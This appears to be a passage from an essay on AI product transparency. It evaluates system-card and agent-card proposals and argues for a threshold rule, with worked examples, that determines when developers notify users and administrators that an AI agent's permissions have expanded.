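Sidhpurwala and colleagues focus on keeping the record up to date. They propose that the developer's software generate a system card each time it builds and releases a product, using the configuration files and databases that the build already depends on. The software would then check the card for missing fields, sign it and give it a version number. A customer's software could read the card and block a release that, for example, uses an older version of a safeguard.

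Their sample log, for an imaginary health chatbot, is a good example. The entry for version 1.3 identifies the hazard, summarizes the fix and lists each part of the card that changed. The entry for version 1.2, which made the chatbot faster, states that no safety components were affected. A similar statement about permissions would save administrators a lot of searching.

But the format is designed around flaws and hazards. Its essential fields include the system's components and the flow of data between them, but the design of any agent is optional, so a developer could publish a valid card without listing the tools an agent can call. To cover permission changes, the format would have to require developers to list the tools and approval rules.

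The practitioners whom Elsayed and Jones interviewed wanted an "agent card", something like a nutrition label. It would name an agent's owner and developer, the tools and MCP servers it uses, its abilities, and how independently it works. It would also include evidence that the agent has only the access it needs. Elsayed and Jones suggest generating the cards from the platforms companies use to build their agents, and they produced a prototype for a security-monitoring agent.

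An agent card would give a new administrator a quick picture of an agent. But the fields that Elsayed and Jones list describe its current state, so someone would have to keep the old cards to find out what had changed. The fields also don't include the trigger or the default.

Generating the record automatically would remove much of the burden on small developers. A product already needs a list of its tools, the scopes it requests and the rules for approving actions in order to run, so software can copy these into a record with little extra work. The platform that hosts a plugin or connected app could produce the record from the tool list the developer has already submitted.

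The objection does hold for tests. OpenAI ran thousands of simulated attacks on dots before release, and a two-person company with a calendar connector can't do the same for every new tool. The company should be able to write "none" in the field for tests without penalty, and customers would still learn more from that than from silence. Somebody also has to explain the combined effect of a change in plain language, because comparing two files probably wouldn't reveal a risk like the one in the invented calendar example.

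### When a change deserves its own notice

Every permission change belongs in the record. A separate message, by email or inside the product, should require two things:

- *A serious effect:* the product can now send, pay, delete, publish, run code or read private content in a way it couldn't before, or needs less approval to do so.
- *No choice:* the change applies to the recipient's account, or to accounts they manage, unless they do something about it.

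In the notation used earlier, let *C* be the set of actions with serious effects. Compare the levels before and after the update, using the settings that apply if the recipient does nothing. The developer should send a notice if, for at least one action *a* in *C*:

*r*<sub>after</sub>(*a*) < *r*<sub>before</sub>(*a*)

Because an action includes its trigger, the rule also covers an existing ability that a stranger's email can now trigger. Developers would need to publish their list of actions in *C*. Otherwise, they could avoid sending notices by defining "serious" narrowly.

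The table applies the rule to changes that OpenAI announced in summer 2026. The first is minor and ChatGPT Work is major.

| Change | Serious effect? | Applies without a choice? | Separate notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugin that searches nine public healthcare sources, 1 September | No | Not needed for the result | No |
| Plugin that reads patient records in Epic, 1 September | Yes | No, an administrator must set it up and each user must sign in | No |
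| ChatGPT Work on by default, 23 July | Yes | Yes | Yes, to administrators before the date |
| Apple Messages, for an individual | Yes | No, the user installs it | No |
| Apple Messages, for a workspace administrator | Yes | Apparently yes, since members can install it | Yes |

The healthcare search plugin only reads public information, but each search sends the user's words to an outside source, and OpenAI warned customers not to include protected health information. If sending a search query were enough to make a tool count as serious, developers would have to send notices about almost every tool. A warning when the user opens the plugin is more proportionate.

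The two results for Apple Messages show that the threshold depends on the reader. An individual installing the plugin sees the macOS permission requests and can stop there, but an administrator finds out only by reading the release notes. By then, an employee may have connected a Mac that holds both personal and work messages.

A developer can't always tell whether the second condition applies. For example, ChatGPT for Word uses the same Microsoft add-in as the Excel and PowerPoint versions. If an organization had already approved the add-in for spreadsheets, ChatGPT might have gained access to its Word documents on 1 October without another decision by the organization. OpenAI may not know which organizations this affects, so it should notify all of them.

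"Choice" also needs a strict definition. According to OpenAI, people can set a default for all apps before they connect any of them, so that decision may determine what an app can do months later. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may be tired or in a hurry when they give them. Only an answer to a question about the change itself should count as a choice. By that standard, a general "allow all" setting wouldn't remove the need for a notice.

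The most serious worry is that people would receive too many notices and stop reading them. In the survey, 33.6% of practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% approved requests by default. People would probably treat permission-change notices the same way if the notices arrived as often as changelog entries.

The Claude Code release of 9 November 2026 is a useful test of this rule because 13 of its visible changelog lines changed permissions. Seven only narrowed them and would need no notice. Of the other six, the two about mods clearly meet the threshold for people who use mods, and one message could cover both. The higher limit on messages between a user's own sessions doesn't meet it.

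The remaining three changes are harder to judge from the changelog. For instance, the extra MCP servers that some developers get matter if those servers can write or read private data. Depending on the details, the release would have needed one to four notices, and most users would have received fewer because some of the changes didn't affect them.

The objection therefore holds against sending a notice for every change, but it is much weaker against sending notices only for changes above a threshold. Even four notices per release would be too many if every release were like this one, because Anthropic sometimes publishes several releases in a week. It could combine notices that don't require a quick decision into a weekly message. It could also make more permission expansions optional, so people who didn't choose them would need no notice.
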